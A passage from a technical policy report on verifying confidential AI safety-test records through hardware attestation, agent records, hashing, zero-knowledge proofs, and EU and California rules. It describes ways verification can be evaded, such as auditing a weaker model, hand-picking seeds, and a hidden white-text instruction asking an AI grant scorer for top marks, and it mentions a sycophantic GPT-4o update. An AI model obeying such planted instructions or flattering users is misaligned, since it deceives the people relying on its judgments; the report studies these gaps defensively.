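| **Audit verifiability**: the result comes from an approved version of the audit | The attestation includes a hash of the audit's code and data |
| **Confidentiality**: the weights and the test questions stay secret | Both parties encrypt their files to a key that exists only inside the environment |
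| **Transparency**: outsiders can inspect the set-up | The parties publish the base software, the build instructions, the hashes and the attestations |
| **Statelessness**: nothing from one user's session remains for the next | Each session starts in a new environment with blank memory and no disk |
| **Output verifiability**: users can tell that an answer came from the audited model | The chip signs each answer together with the model's hash and the result |

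The researchers built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology. It ran on ordinary processors rather than the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run AI models. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (news articles to summarize) and ToxicChat (real user messages that sometimes provoke toxic replies). They repeated the tests without the enclave's protection, and with the uncompressed model on a GPU. Speeds and prices are per token, a piece of text of about four characters.

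| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU accuracy | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| Unprotected, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| Unprotected, 8 cores at the same hourly price | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| Unprotected GPU, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

Protection roughly doubled the cost on the same kind of processor. Schnabl and colleagues also give an overhead of 21.7 times over GPU inference, but that figure is for the unprotected processor. Based on the table, the protected version cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

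If each of the 20 break-in runs produced 100,000 tokens, the whole test would take almost 13 days and cost $116 on the protected machine, compared with under three hours and $2.40 on the GPU. A developer could easily afford this, but the wait could delay a release. These figures are for a model much smaller than the ones regulators worry about. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to as little as five times on GPUs with built-in protection.

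The protected environment didn't noticeably change the answers, since the small differences between the first three rows are about what random sampling would produce. The GPU run scored higher on MMLU, where it used both full precision and a different context size. The higher score matters because the design lets a developer audit *M*_q and release *M*. The attestation proves that the environment made *M*_q from *M*, but *M*_q could be weaker and fail to break into the network when *M* would succeed.

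They also acknowledge that users might still extract information about the model through their prompts, and that everyone has to trust the hardware vendor, in this case Amazon. Running the same audit on several makers' chips would let readers choose which maker to trust for the result. But it would also make the model and the test questions less secure, because a leak from any one chip would expose them.

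### A secret model and secret questions

Trask and colleagues, most of whom work at Google or the privacy-software group OpenMined, have since tried the idea with a commercial model and a GPU. They loaded Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into a protected environment on an Nvidia H100 in Google's cloud. The model answered unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons and, separately, from Singapore's AI safety institute. They describe the pilot as the first to keep both a company's proprietary model and another organisation's closed benchmark secret in this way. The slowdown they cite, under 5%, comes from a 2023 Nvidia article rather than the pilot, so it shouldn't count as a second measurement.

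Each side may also want to hide parts of its code from the other. The software allows this if the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the environment. The other side reads the rest, and nothing runs until both approve.

Whoever hosts the environment can still switch it off, so a developer that hosted its own break-in test could stop it after a bad start and begin again. The regulator would detect this only if each launch left an entry in a log the developer couldn't edit.

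### Grant applications marked by an AI model

Bicakci (2026) applies the technique to public research funding in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*. An agency uses a language model to help score proposals and keeps the scoring rubric secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to it. A rejected applicant wants evidence that the agency used the announced model and rubric on the proposal as submitted.

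The agency first publishes a signed manifest in a transparency log, with the hashes of the approved model, rubric, prompt and software. These are the reference values, and the agency can't change them later without leaving a trace. For each proposal, the environment produces a signed bundle with these contents:

*E* = {*H*_orig, *H*_can, *H*_I, *H*_O, *M*, *A*, *τ*, *O*}

*H*_orig is the hash of the file the applicant sent, and *H*_can is the hash of a cleaned copy. *H*_I is the hash of the model's complete input, including the rubric, and *H*_O is the hash of the output *O*. *M* is the measurement, *A* is the chip's attestation, and *τ* is a timestamp from an outside authority. An appeal board can check *H*_orig against the original file, *M* against the manifest, and *H*_O against the scores.

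Cleaning is necessary because an applicant can hide an instruction in white text, such as a request for the highest score. The software removes invisible content and reports what it found. Cleaning happens outside the protected environment, so the agency could also remove a paragraph that helps the applicant. The board can detect this by cleaning the original file again and comparing the hashes.

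Bicakci says the bundle proves only that this model applied this rubric to this text, not that the rubric is fair or the scores are sensible. He also sees a conflict of interest if the agency maintains the manifest that defines correct behaviour, and would prefer that an independent party maintain it. The 20-run test has the same problem, because a developer that publishes the reference value for its own test program can approve a weak test. The design is still a proposal, with no prototype or measurements.

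### TRACE

In August 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, announced that it would oversee TRACE, a specification for attested records of what AI agents do. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OPAQUE developed it. OPAQUE sells confidential computing, which runs workloads in trusted execution environments. The foundation also credits AMD, Intel, Microsoft and TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, although TII (2026) lists Microsoft only as a supporter. OPAQUE and the chip makers stand to gain if customers demand such records.

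An example record on the TRACE package page contains a hash of the model's weights, the chip's measurement, a hash of the policy the agent had to follow, the number of tool calls, a hash of their transcript, and a verifier's verdict. TRACE reuses existing standards, including the roles in RFC 9334 and the SCITT log. The June version was a developer preview that could still change.

A TRACE record is evidence of which policy the software loaded and which tool calls passed through it. An action by another route would leave no entry, so the record supports less than OPAQUE's chief executive claims, which is that people can use TRACE to prove what agents actually did. The example also names a Claude model and gives a hash of its weights. If the agent uses that model over the internet, the chip in the agent's machine can't measure the weights, so anyone relying on the hash has to trust the provider.

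The foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems can account for a large share of such a figure, and downloads don't show that the records are reliable. The announcement cites no independent test. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) comes closest, describing an experiment with a similar combination of attestation and agent records. When the experimenters swapped in a different outcome, the check correctly failed. But they used a software imitation of a security chip and an invented record, so the experiment shows that the protocol works but doesn't test it on real hardware. The paper also notes that a third party usually can't rerun a language model and get the same output. An attested transcript therefore shows only that the model did this once, and the regulator still needs all 20 transcripts to judge how often it succeeds.

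### Whom the regulator has to trust

Hardware attestation depends first on trusting the chip maker. If its certification keys leak, whoever obtains them can certify a fake chip, and every later check will pass. Bicakci warns that some states may be able to forge attestations that ordinary attackers can't, which matters most when governments use them to check on one another. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for special hardware, but he considers them far too slow for large language models at present.

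Somebody also has to read the measured code, because the regulator may have the right hash for a scoring script that counts half the successes as failures. Whoever publishes the reference values can approve such a script by mistake or on purpose, so the regulator should get the values from someone other than the developer, or repeat the build itself.

Research in 2025 showed that people with physical access to a machine can forge attestations from some current chips, as SecurityWeek reported. AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025). Intel (2025) likewise stated that the findings didn't change its view that such attacks are out of scope.

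That position is defensible for the chips' main market. A bank that rents a server mostly fears hackers and prying administrators, and the cloud company guards the building. With a safety record, the machine's owner may be the party under suspicion, and it can tamper with the hardware in private for as long as it likes. Under RFC 9334, too, a verifier may trust a device on its own premises but not one that others own. If the developer runs the 20-run test on its own machine with an affected chip, the attestation offers little more protection against a determined developer than the developer's ordinary signature. It can still catch honest mistakes, such as loading the wrong model version, and fraud by staff who can't get into the data centre.

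The obvious remedy is to run the test in a building the developer doesn't control, such as one belonging to an auditor or to a cloud company with no stake in the result. Neither prototype fully meets this condition. Trask and colleagues argue that cheating would require the cloud company and the chip maker to collude, but on an affected chip the cloud company could cheat alone. In their pilot, Google owned both the cloud and the model. Amazon designs Nitro and runs the cloud that uses it, so an attested test of one of Amazon's own models would depend entirely on Amazon.

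### A faultless test of the wrong model

A record can be true, and its attestation genuine, but describe a model that no customer will ever use. Suppose an auditor hosts the machine, an outside expert has approved the test program, and the model breaks in on 2 of 20 runs. The developer then trains the model for another two weeks and releases the result under the same name. The record describes the model as it was before that extra training.

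Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) give a precise account of this failure in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*. They treat a public model name *i* as a pointer to some configuration *s*, and call the pointer stable over a context *C*, such as all customers for a year, if

*r*(*i*; *c*) = *s* for every observation *c* in *C*.

A safety claim is bound if the name it uses for a system will keep referring to the same system wherever people use the claim. Otherwise it is unbound, and may be true of a system that nobody can now identify.

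A claim that isn't bound to an exact version of a model can mislead even when everyone acts in good faith. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually eager to agree with its users, and the company reversed it within four days. The model kept the same name throughout, so researchers who had tested it the week before couldn't tell whether their findings still applied. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of the configuration label that OpenAI returns with its answers, covering six model names over two months. None of the names met their definition of stable, including those with a fixed date. Some of the changes may have been harmless, since a configuration includes the hardware and serving software, but an outsider can't tell which.

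A hash of the weights alone is therefore not enough, because the 20-run result also depends on the system prompt, the tools, the safety filters and the limits on how long the model may work. A model that failed with only a command line might succeed once customers connect it to better tools.

Two attestations that match can close the gap. Let *w* be the hash of the weights, *g* the hash of the rest of the configuration, *e* the hash of the test program and *R* the result. The test machine produces

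*T* = Sign(*w* ‖ *g* ‖ *e* ‖ *R*)

and the machine that serves a customer produces

*S* = Sign(*w*′ ‖ *g*′ ‖ *n* ‖ *pk*)

where *n* is the customer's nonce. The customer's software accepts the service only if *w*′ = *w* and *g*′ = *g*, and then encrypts its prompts to *pk*. Without *pk*, the developer could show the customer an attestation from one machine and send the prompts to another. The inference step in *Attestable Audits* works along these lines, although it would need *g* as well as the model's hash and an exact match between the model tested and the model served.

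This binding is strict because even an improved safety filter changes *g*. The developer could publish a separate hash for each component, and the regulator could decide in advance which changes require a new test. New weights or tools should probably require a new break-in test, but a faster web server shouldn't.

Attested service is still uncommon, so this half of the binding is the harder one to get. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google and Amazon sell protected environments but don't offer attested answers through Vertex AI and Bedrock, their main services for renting models. Bicakci cites a Microsoft service that does run models this way. Where the developer offers nothing similar, the regulator could send inspectors to hash the files on servers they pick at random. That would tie the record only to those servers on that day, and the regulator would have to rely on the developer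 for other servers and other days.

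## Verifying records that must stay confidential

Attestation can tie the 20-run result to the model on sale without anyone publishing the model's weights, but the rest of the record is sensitive too. Transcripts of successful runs are instructions for breaking into a network. If the test tasks became public, developers could train their next models on them. The record also names the person who approved the release, and incident reports may quote users' private messages. Auditors can read such material on the developer's premises, but most relying parties will never get that access, so they need evidence about a record they can't see.

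### Logging only a hash

The simplest way to keep a record confidential is to log only its hash, as SCITT allows, but a plain hash doesn't hide a record that outsiders can guess. If the record is just "pass" or "fail", a competitor can hash both words and see which one matches the log. Longer records are often no safer, because most of their text is predictable. Suppose the competitor knows the developer's template and the model's name, and is unsure only of the date (365 possibilities), the approver (10 people) and the number of successes (21 values). There are then 76,650 possible records, which a laptop can hash in under a second.

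Hashing each record together with its own salt, a long random number, prevents this. If the developer reused a salt, anyone who received it with one record could again try to guess the others, and identical records would have identical hashes.

The developer also has to keep the salt, because nobody can match the record to the log without it. A developer that wants to hide a result could claim to have lost the salt. The regulator can guard against this by treating any entry the developer can't open as a failed test.

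### What the log still reveals

Even with a salt, outsiders can see that a record exists and when the developer filed it. They might infer a difficult round of testing from forty entries in the week before a launch, or an incident from a burst of entries at 3 a.m. A SCITT envelope also names the issuer and the subject, so a developer could disclose an unannounced model by filing a test under its name. Birkholz and colleagues warn that someone who compares a log with related storage systems may be able to work out the order in which a company built, signed and uploaded its products.

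The length of a record can also reveal something about its contents. Kao gives the example of medical logs, where a large entry may indicate a scan or long clinical notes. In a break-in test, a long transcript might mean that the model got further into the network. Kao proposes giving every entry the same number of fields, each of a fixed length. Entries in a log of salted hashes are already the same length, since every hash is 32 bytes.

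The developer could hide the timing and number of its records by filing a fixed number of entries at a fixed hour each day, using salted hashes of blank records to fill any unused entries. It could later open the blanks for the regulator to show that they hid nothing. This would delay records by up to a day, making the log less useful for showing whether the test plan came before the result.

A log's operator may learn more than its readers do. Under the SCITT standard, issuers trust the service to keep their submissions confidential and must judge for themselves whether its security is adequate. A service can choose to retain only hashes, but it has already seen the records by then. A developer can avoid this risk by hashing its record before sending it, but the service then can't check the contents and would accept, for example, a test report with the total missing.

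### Revealing some fields and hiding others

A single hash forces the developer to show a reader the whole record or nothing. Selective disclosure avoids this by committing to each field separately. Suppose the test report has four fields:

*m*₁ = the model version

*m*₂ = the total, 2 successes in 20 runs

*m*₃ = the transcripts

*m*₄ = the approver's name

The developer picks four salts and computes

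*c*ᵢ = H(*r*ᵢ ‖ *m*ᵢ) for each field

*C* = H(*c*₁ ‖ *c*₂ ‖ *c*₃ ‖ *c*₄)

The developer signs *C* and puts it in the log. A customer who wants to know the result receives *m*₁ and *m*₂ with their salts, but only the hashes *c*₃ and *c*₄ for the other two fields. The customer computes *c*₁ and *c*₂, joins all four hashes, hashes the combined string and compares the output with *C*. If they match, the version and the total are the ones the developer logged. The customer learns nothing about the transcripts or the approver, while the regulator can receive all four fields.

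Each field needs its own salt. If one salt protected the whole report, the customer could hash the names of the developer's managers with it until a result matched *c*₄. Kao's scheme also hashes each field separately but adds no salt, so anyone who sees the hashes can guess a short field unless the designer puts a random value in it.

Readers also need to know what each position in the report means. Otherwise the developer could include two totals, one with the model's safety filters on and one with them off, and reveal only the better one. A public template, logged before the test, would prevent this.

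If the developer commits separately to the outcome and transcript of each run, the regulator can check a sample. Suppose the model succeeded in 5 runs and someone marked 3 of those as failures. The regulator waits until *C* is in the log, then picks 5 runs at random and asks to see them. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the false entries is

1 − (17 × 16 × 15 × 14 × 13) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) ≈ 60%

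This works only if the transcripts are genuine, because a developer who also rewrote them would still pass. Selective disclosure reveals what the developer wrote in a field, but it can't show that a hidden model produced the hidden transcripts.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party (the prover) convince another (the verifier) that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else. Soundness means a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false statement. The zero-knowledge property means the verifier could have generated something indistinguishable from the proof without access to the hidden data, so the proof can't have revealed the data.

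For a model with secret weights *W*, the statement might be:

"I know weights *W* such that H(*W*) = *h* and *f*(*x*, *W*) = *y*."

Here *h* is a published hash, *x* is the test question, *y* is the answer, and *f* is the computation that the model performs.

Some computations are much easier to check than to repeat. One example is multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), which takes up most of a language model's running time. If a prover claims that *AB* = *C*, the verifier can pick a random column of numbers *v* and compare *A*(*Bv*) with *Cv*, which takes far less work than multiplying *A* by *B*. In arithmetic modulo a prime *p*, a wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/*p*, or about one in 2 billion for the 31-bit primes that some recent systems use. Proof systems apply related checks to numbers that the prover has committed to but not revealed. The prover usually gets the random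 choices by hashing its own commitments, so it can't know them before it has fixed its numbers, and the result is a file that anyone can check later.

### The first proofs of test results

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this to test scores. A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. The method has four steps.

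1. Software translates the model into a circuit, a long list of equations that describe its calculations. It also produces a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them.
2. The developer runs the model on the test questions in the usual way.
3. For each question, the developer makes a proof in which the weights are secret and the question is public. The proof includes the hash of the weights and the model's answer.
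4. The developer bundles the proofs. Readers check each one, confirm that the hash is always the same, and work out the score.

The bundle discloses every answer, so a competitor could train a copy of the model on the answers. But disclosure lets outsiders look for faults that the test wasn't designed to find, such as a face-recognition model working best on white men. A developer that wants to keep the answers secret can add a further proof that reveals only the score.

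South and colleagues tried this on eight kinds of model, including these four.

| Model | Parameters | Time to make one proof | Time to check it | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 30 | 0.1 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 13 KB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 15 KB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1.07 million | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 1.9 MB |
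| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 0.7 MB |

The language model's proving key took up 219 GB, and South and colleagues found that key size was the main obstacle to larger models. A language model also needs a separate proof for every token it writes. If the 20 runs produced 100,000 tokens each, proving them all at 46 minutes per token would take one machine about 176 years, even though this model is some 30,000 times smaller than the one in *Attestable Audits*.

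### Larger models and lower costs

Progress since then has been fast. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) lists zkLLM and zkPyTorch as early milestones. zkLLM proved the output of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, and zkPyTorch took 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B. But proving an output still took far longer than generating it. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that another system, zkGPT, needed 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens that the same machine had generated in 94.55 milliseconds, about 1,560 times as long.

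*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reduces that ratio to between 41 and 50. It proved 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics chip, for 6.4 cents. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, so each proof reveals a little about the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. He intends the present version for open models and for auditors who can handle a proof of over 100 MB.

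The largest model with a published proof appears to be Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. Anthropic's system FlashProve proves the model's output without revealing its weights. The figures below for FlashProve come from Solberg's comparison with his own system, and those for zkLLM come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

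| System | Model | Proving speed | Proof size | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one inference | 183 KB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | About 111 tokens per second | 18.8 MB | Yes |

These speeds aren't directly comparable because the systems prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the one token that follows a passage of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but to a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't check sampling, the random choice among likely next tokens that makes a model's answers vary. Sable does, using a random seed that depends on a number from the client. In the 20-run test, a developer free to choose its own seeds could try hundreds and prove only the 20 runs in which the model did worst.

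Both systems prove a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, because ordinary decimal arithmetic gives slightly different results on different hardware. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B gave the same most likely token as the original in 86.3% of positions. As with the compressed model in *Attestable Audits*, the developer would have to sell the version it tested.

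FlashProve's commitment to the weights can support at most 688,127 batches of proofs before secrecy is at risk. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) removes that limit by masking the weights afresh in each proof. The developer commits to the weights when it publishes the model, before anyone asks for a proof. The method needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or 13 terabytes for a model of Maverick's size.

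Some researchers save work by proving only part of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves the calculation for randomly chosen layers of a model, and has been tested on up to 70 billion parameters, though only in a single run at that size. If a developer tampered with one layer out of 80 and the verifier sampled 8, the chance of detection would be 10%. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers audits of models with up to 13 billion parameters, but it calculates its times by adding up benchmarks for separate operations, so a complete run could take longer.

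In September 2026, *Beyond Training* rated zero-knowledge proofs of AI outputs as still requiring research, and found that none of the four vendors it studied offered them. It put their cost for the most advanced models orders of magnitude above what is commercially viable. That still seems right for proving every reply to every customer, but a safety test involves far less text. At Solberg's rate, proving the test's 2 million tokens in pieces of 4,096 would take about 12.5 hours on one chip and cost $31. The real cost would be higher, because an agent has to keep track of everything it has done in a run, and part of the work of proving grows with the square of the run's length. Solberg's longest test was 16,384 tokens, well short of the 100,000 in each run.

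### What the proof leaves open

A proof shows that the prover has some weights that produced these answers. South and colleagues point out that this is enough to confirm a scientific claim, but customers also need to know that the developer is using the same weights to serve them. The developer can prove this for an individual reply by making another proof with the same hash, but that proof covers only that reply. To save money, customers could challenge only suspicious replies or a random sample.

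The proof also has to be tied to weights that the regulator can identify. *ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for bank supervision, reports that its current software does not meet this requirement because it builds the weights into the circuit. An examiner can confirm that some set of weights produced the result, but can't separately check that they are the ones the bank disclosed. For the 20-run test, the developer should first log a commitment to the weights, then use that commitment in every later proof.

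Unlike a trusted execution environment, a zero-knowledge proof can't hide an auditor's test questions from the developer, who needs both the questions and the weights to make the proof. But if the developer logs a commitment to the weights before the auditor sends the questions, the developer can't train that model on them. The auditor would need new questions for the next model.

A developer can also keep the test questions secret by publishing only their hash and proving its score on them. South and colleagues call such a result "information-free in a vacuum", because the questions could be trivial. Someone the public trusts therefore has to have read them. Even when the questions are public, they write, the proof is only as useful as the test.

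As with hardware attestation, the developer could also make the practice network harder to break into, unless the proof included a simulation of the network. A simpler case would be proving confidentially that code written by a model passes its tests, but South and colleagues expect even this to be much harder than proving the model's answers.

### Erasing personal data from an append-only log

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people can in many circumstances require an organisation to erase their personal data, but an append-only log is designed to make erasure impossible. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addressed this conflict in draft guidelines in April 2025 and adopted the final version in July 2026. Its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) do not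 accept technical impossibility as an excuse. If a blockchain's designers provided no way to erase data, its users may have to delete the whole chain.

The guidelines apply only partly to a blockchain that a single organisation runs for itself, but the EDPB suggests that their safeguards could be useful for any blockchain that handles personal data. The same reasoning should apply to transparency logs.

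The usual solution is to keep the personal data outside the log, put only a salted hash of it in the log, and delete the data and the salt on request. The salt has to be deleted too because anyone who still had it could hash it with each name on a list and see which one matched. The log itself doesn't change, so its proofs remain valid.

The remaining hash may still be personal data. The EDPB treats a salted hash as personal data as long as the salt exists. It says that once the salt is deleted, the hash should no longer be linkable to the original data, provided that nobody has broken the hash function and that the salt was well chosen and never leaked. This suggests that the remaining hash would usually be anonymous, but the developer would also have to make sure that every regulator or customer who received the salt had deleted it.

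The EDPB is more confident about perfectly hiding commitments. Every possible record fits the published value equally well, given a suitable random number, so even unlimited computing power couldn't reveal the real one. The secrecy of a salted hash depends on nobody being able to try every salt. The drawback of perfect hiding is that someone with enough computing power could open the commitment to a different record.

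A cautious developer shouldn't treat any of this as a guarantee. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the EDPB advises against putting hashed personal data on a blockchain because erasure requests are hard to satisfy. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) rejected requests to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant. Its position may become clearer, as it has also opened a consultation on draft anonymisation guidelines, according to the law firm Gornitzky's *EDPB Publishes New Guidance on Blockchain, Anonymisation and Web Scraping for AI* (2026).

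With selective disclosure, the developer can erase one field and still prove the rest of the report. If the head of safety leaves the company and successfully requests erasure, the developer can delete the name (*m*₄) and *r*₄ but keep *c*₄. Customers can still check the model version and the total against *C*. If the whole report had a single hash, deleting the name would leave the developer unable to prove any of it.

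Signatures need similar care because they can also reveal personal data. The EDPB counts public keys and account names as personal data if they can identify someone, and expects organisations to limit how long they keep them. If the head of safety signs through Sigstore, her email address goes into a public log that nobody can edit. The developer could instead sign the entry with a company key and put her personal signature in the fourth field beside her name. The regulator could then check who approved the release, and the developer could still erase her name and signature later.

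A developer might also use an erasure request as a pretext for destroying an embarrassing record. The GDPR lets an organisation refuse to erase data that it is legally required to keep, and the EDPB cites EU financial rules that require firms to keep some customer records for at least five years. A similar retention period for safety records would stop the developer from deleting the approver's name while an investigation was still likely. When the developer erases the name after that period, it should log which field it erased and why, so that a later reader can tell a lawful erasure from a missing record.

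## Registries, notaries and auditors as trusted third parties

If the law allows it, institutions can require a developer to hand over its 20-run record and can send someone into the laboratory to watch the runs, which hashes and proofs can't do. AI laws mostly rely on registries and auditors, or on the developer's own filing system, rather than on cryptography.

### Four jobs

A developer that claims to have "registered" a safety test may only have uploaded a file. How much a regulator can conclude from the registration depends on what the receiving institution checks.

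A depository stores what people file and gives out copies. If a developer deposits its record on release day, nobody at the company can later alter the deposited copy, and the depository can confirm the filing date. The depository does not assess the quality of the reports it accepts.

A notary confirms who signed a document and when. If an AI company's head of safety showed her passport and signed a model's release approval in front of a notary, she would find it hard to claim later that a colleague had used her login. Notaries in the United States don't check whether the document is true. Notaries in France and Germany advise on the law and can refuse an unlawful contract, but they wouldn't know whether a penetration test was done well.

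An examining registrar checks a filing against rules and can refuse it. It might reject the 20-run record because the developer never filed a test plan, or because the released model's hash differs from the tested model's. SCITT's registration policies can automate checks like these. A filing that meets the rules will still be accepted if it contains a false number.

An auditor tests whether the record is true by watching the runs, reading the transcripts or repeating the test. Repeating the test may not settle the question, because results vary by chance. Suppose the model breaks in on one attempt in ten, on average, and the developer honestly recorded 2 successes. The auditor's own 20 runs would produce 3 or more successes about 32% of the time. If the true rate were instead one in four, the auditor would see 2 or fewer about 9% of the time, and might wrongly clear the model. An auditor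 who wants to contradict the developer therefore needs many more runs or the original transcripts.

Whoever relies on these institutions has to trust them in four respects, which matter to different degrees for each job.

| Job | Honesty | Competence | Independence from whoever pays | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depository | Doesn't alter, back-date or hide filings | Keeps secure backups | Matters if a paying client wants a filing to disappear | Vital if it holds the only outside copy |
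| Notary | Doesn't certify an absent signatory or a false date | Recognises forged identity papers | Matters if the signatory is a regular client | Less important, since the certificate stays with the document |
| Examining registrar | Applies the same rules to everyone | Understands the rules and how people evade them | Matters if its budget depends on the companies it examines | Needed for later corrections |
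| Auditor | Reports what it found | Can design and judge a break-in test | Matters most, because the developer usually chooses and pays it | Its working papers must outlast the firm |

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires many records and leaves most of them with the company. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the text as amended in July 2026. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep any of these logs it controls for at least six months. Under Article 18, the provider must also keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. An authority can see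 the logs and the documentation if it makes a reasoned request.

None of these three articles requires tamper evidence. A provider doesn't need hashes, timestamps or an outside copy, and could comply with a text file that its own staff can edit. Annex IV does require the responsible people to date and sign test reports, which helps establish the reports' origin, but those people write the date themselves. Article 15 requires protection against outsiders who try to alter a system's behaviour, but this doesn't stop a provider from altering its own logs.

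Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand. The 20-run test fits this rule well, because its limit of 2 successes in 20 runs is such a threshold. Without an outside timestamp, though, the authority has only the provider's word that it set the limit before the test. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also a weakness, because a regulator who asks for them a year after the test, as in the running example, might learn that the provider had lawfully deleted them.

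The model in the example would probably come under a different part of the Act, because it is a general-purpose model and may not be a high-risk system. Since August 2025, Articles 53 and 55 have required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, document the results and give the documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The logging duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, according to the *Article 12* page of a website that tracks the Act. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. Legislators attribute the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities in the recitals of the amending regulation,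 the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Article 49 of the Act also requires providers of most Annex III systems to register them in a database before sale, and Article 71 puts the Commission in charge of that database. The public can read most entries, but those for policing and migration systems go in a restricted section. Providers fill in their own entries, with details such as the system's purpose and any certificate it holds. The Omnibus also changed the registration duty, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The database is essentially a depository for these entries, and customers can't look up safety test transcripts in it.

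If a provider goes bankrupt, its records could be lost. Article 18 requires each member state to decide how the documentation will remain available for the rest of the ten years. An outside depository would be the obvious solution, and member states could require providers to use one from the start.

### California, New York, Illinois and China

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish a transparency report, with a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, before they release a frontier model, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and, usually every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or within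 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The incident reports are exempt from public-records laws, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, and the office compiles them into an anonymised annual report.

For the 20-run test, the developer would put a summary on its own website, and no state office would automatically receive the transcripts. The developer may redact what it publishes but must keep the unredacted version for five years. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek penalties. But according to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill doesn't prescribe particular standards for the disclosures, so two developers could summarise the same result in ways that a reader can't compare.

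Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the idea behind SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice. Companies know most about the technology, so they design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies have the power to verify their claims. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) first outlined this approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

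These two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because having the power to verify doesn't mean that anyone does so routinely. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves write that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that the state receives enough information about serious incidents. They also treat some basic matters as choices for the state to make when implementing the law, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

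In September 2026 California added two laws about the people who check AI companies. One of them, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), requires a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. The auditor's report must cover the results and the evidence for them, any shortcomings, and any material gaps in the auditor's access. The auditor must sign and date a statement that the audit followed the law, keep the supporting documents for at least ten years, and give the report to the audited company. The auditor doesn't have to publish the report or send it to the state.

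The registry does very little vetting. An auditor submits its contact details, its certifications and a description of its methods, and the state publishes them with a notice that registration isn't an endorsement. The state may investigate if someone reports misconduct, and can remove an auditor from the registry. A customer who saw a registration number on an audit of the 20-run test would therefore know whom to complain about, but not whether the auditor understands computer security.

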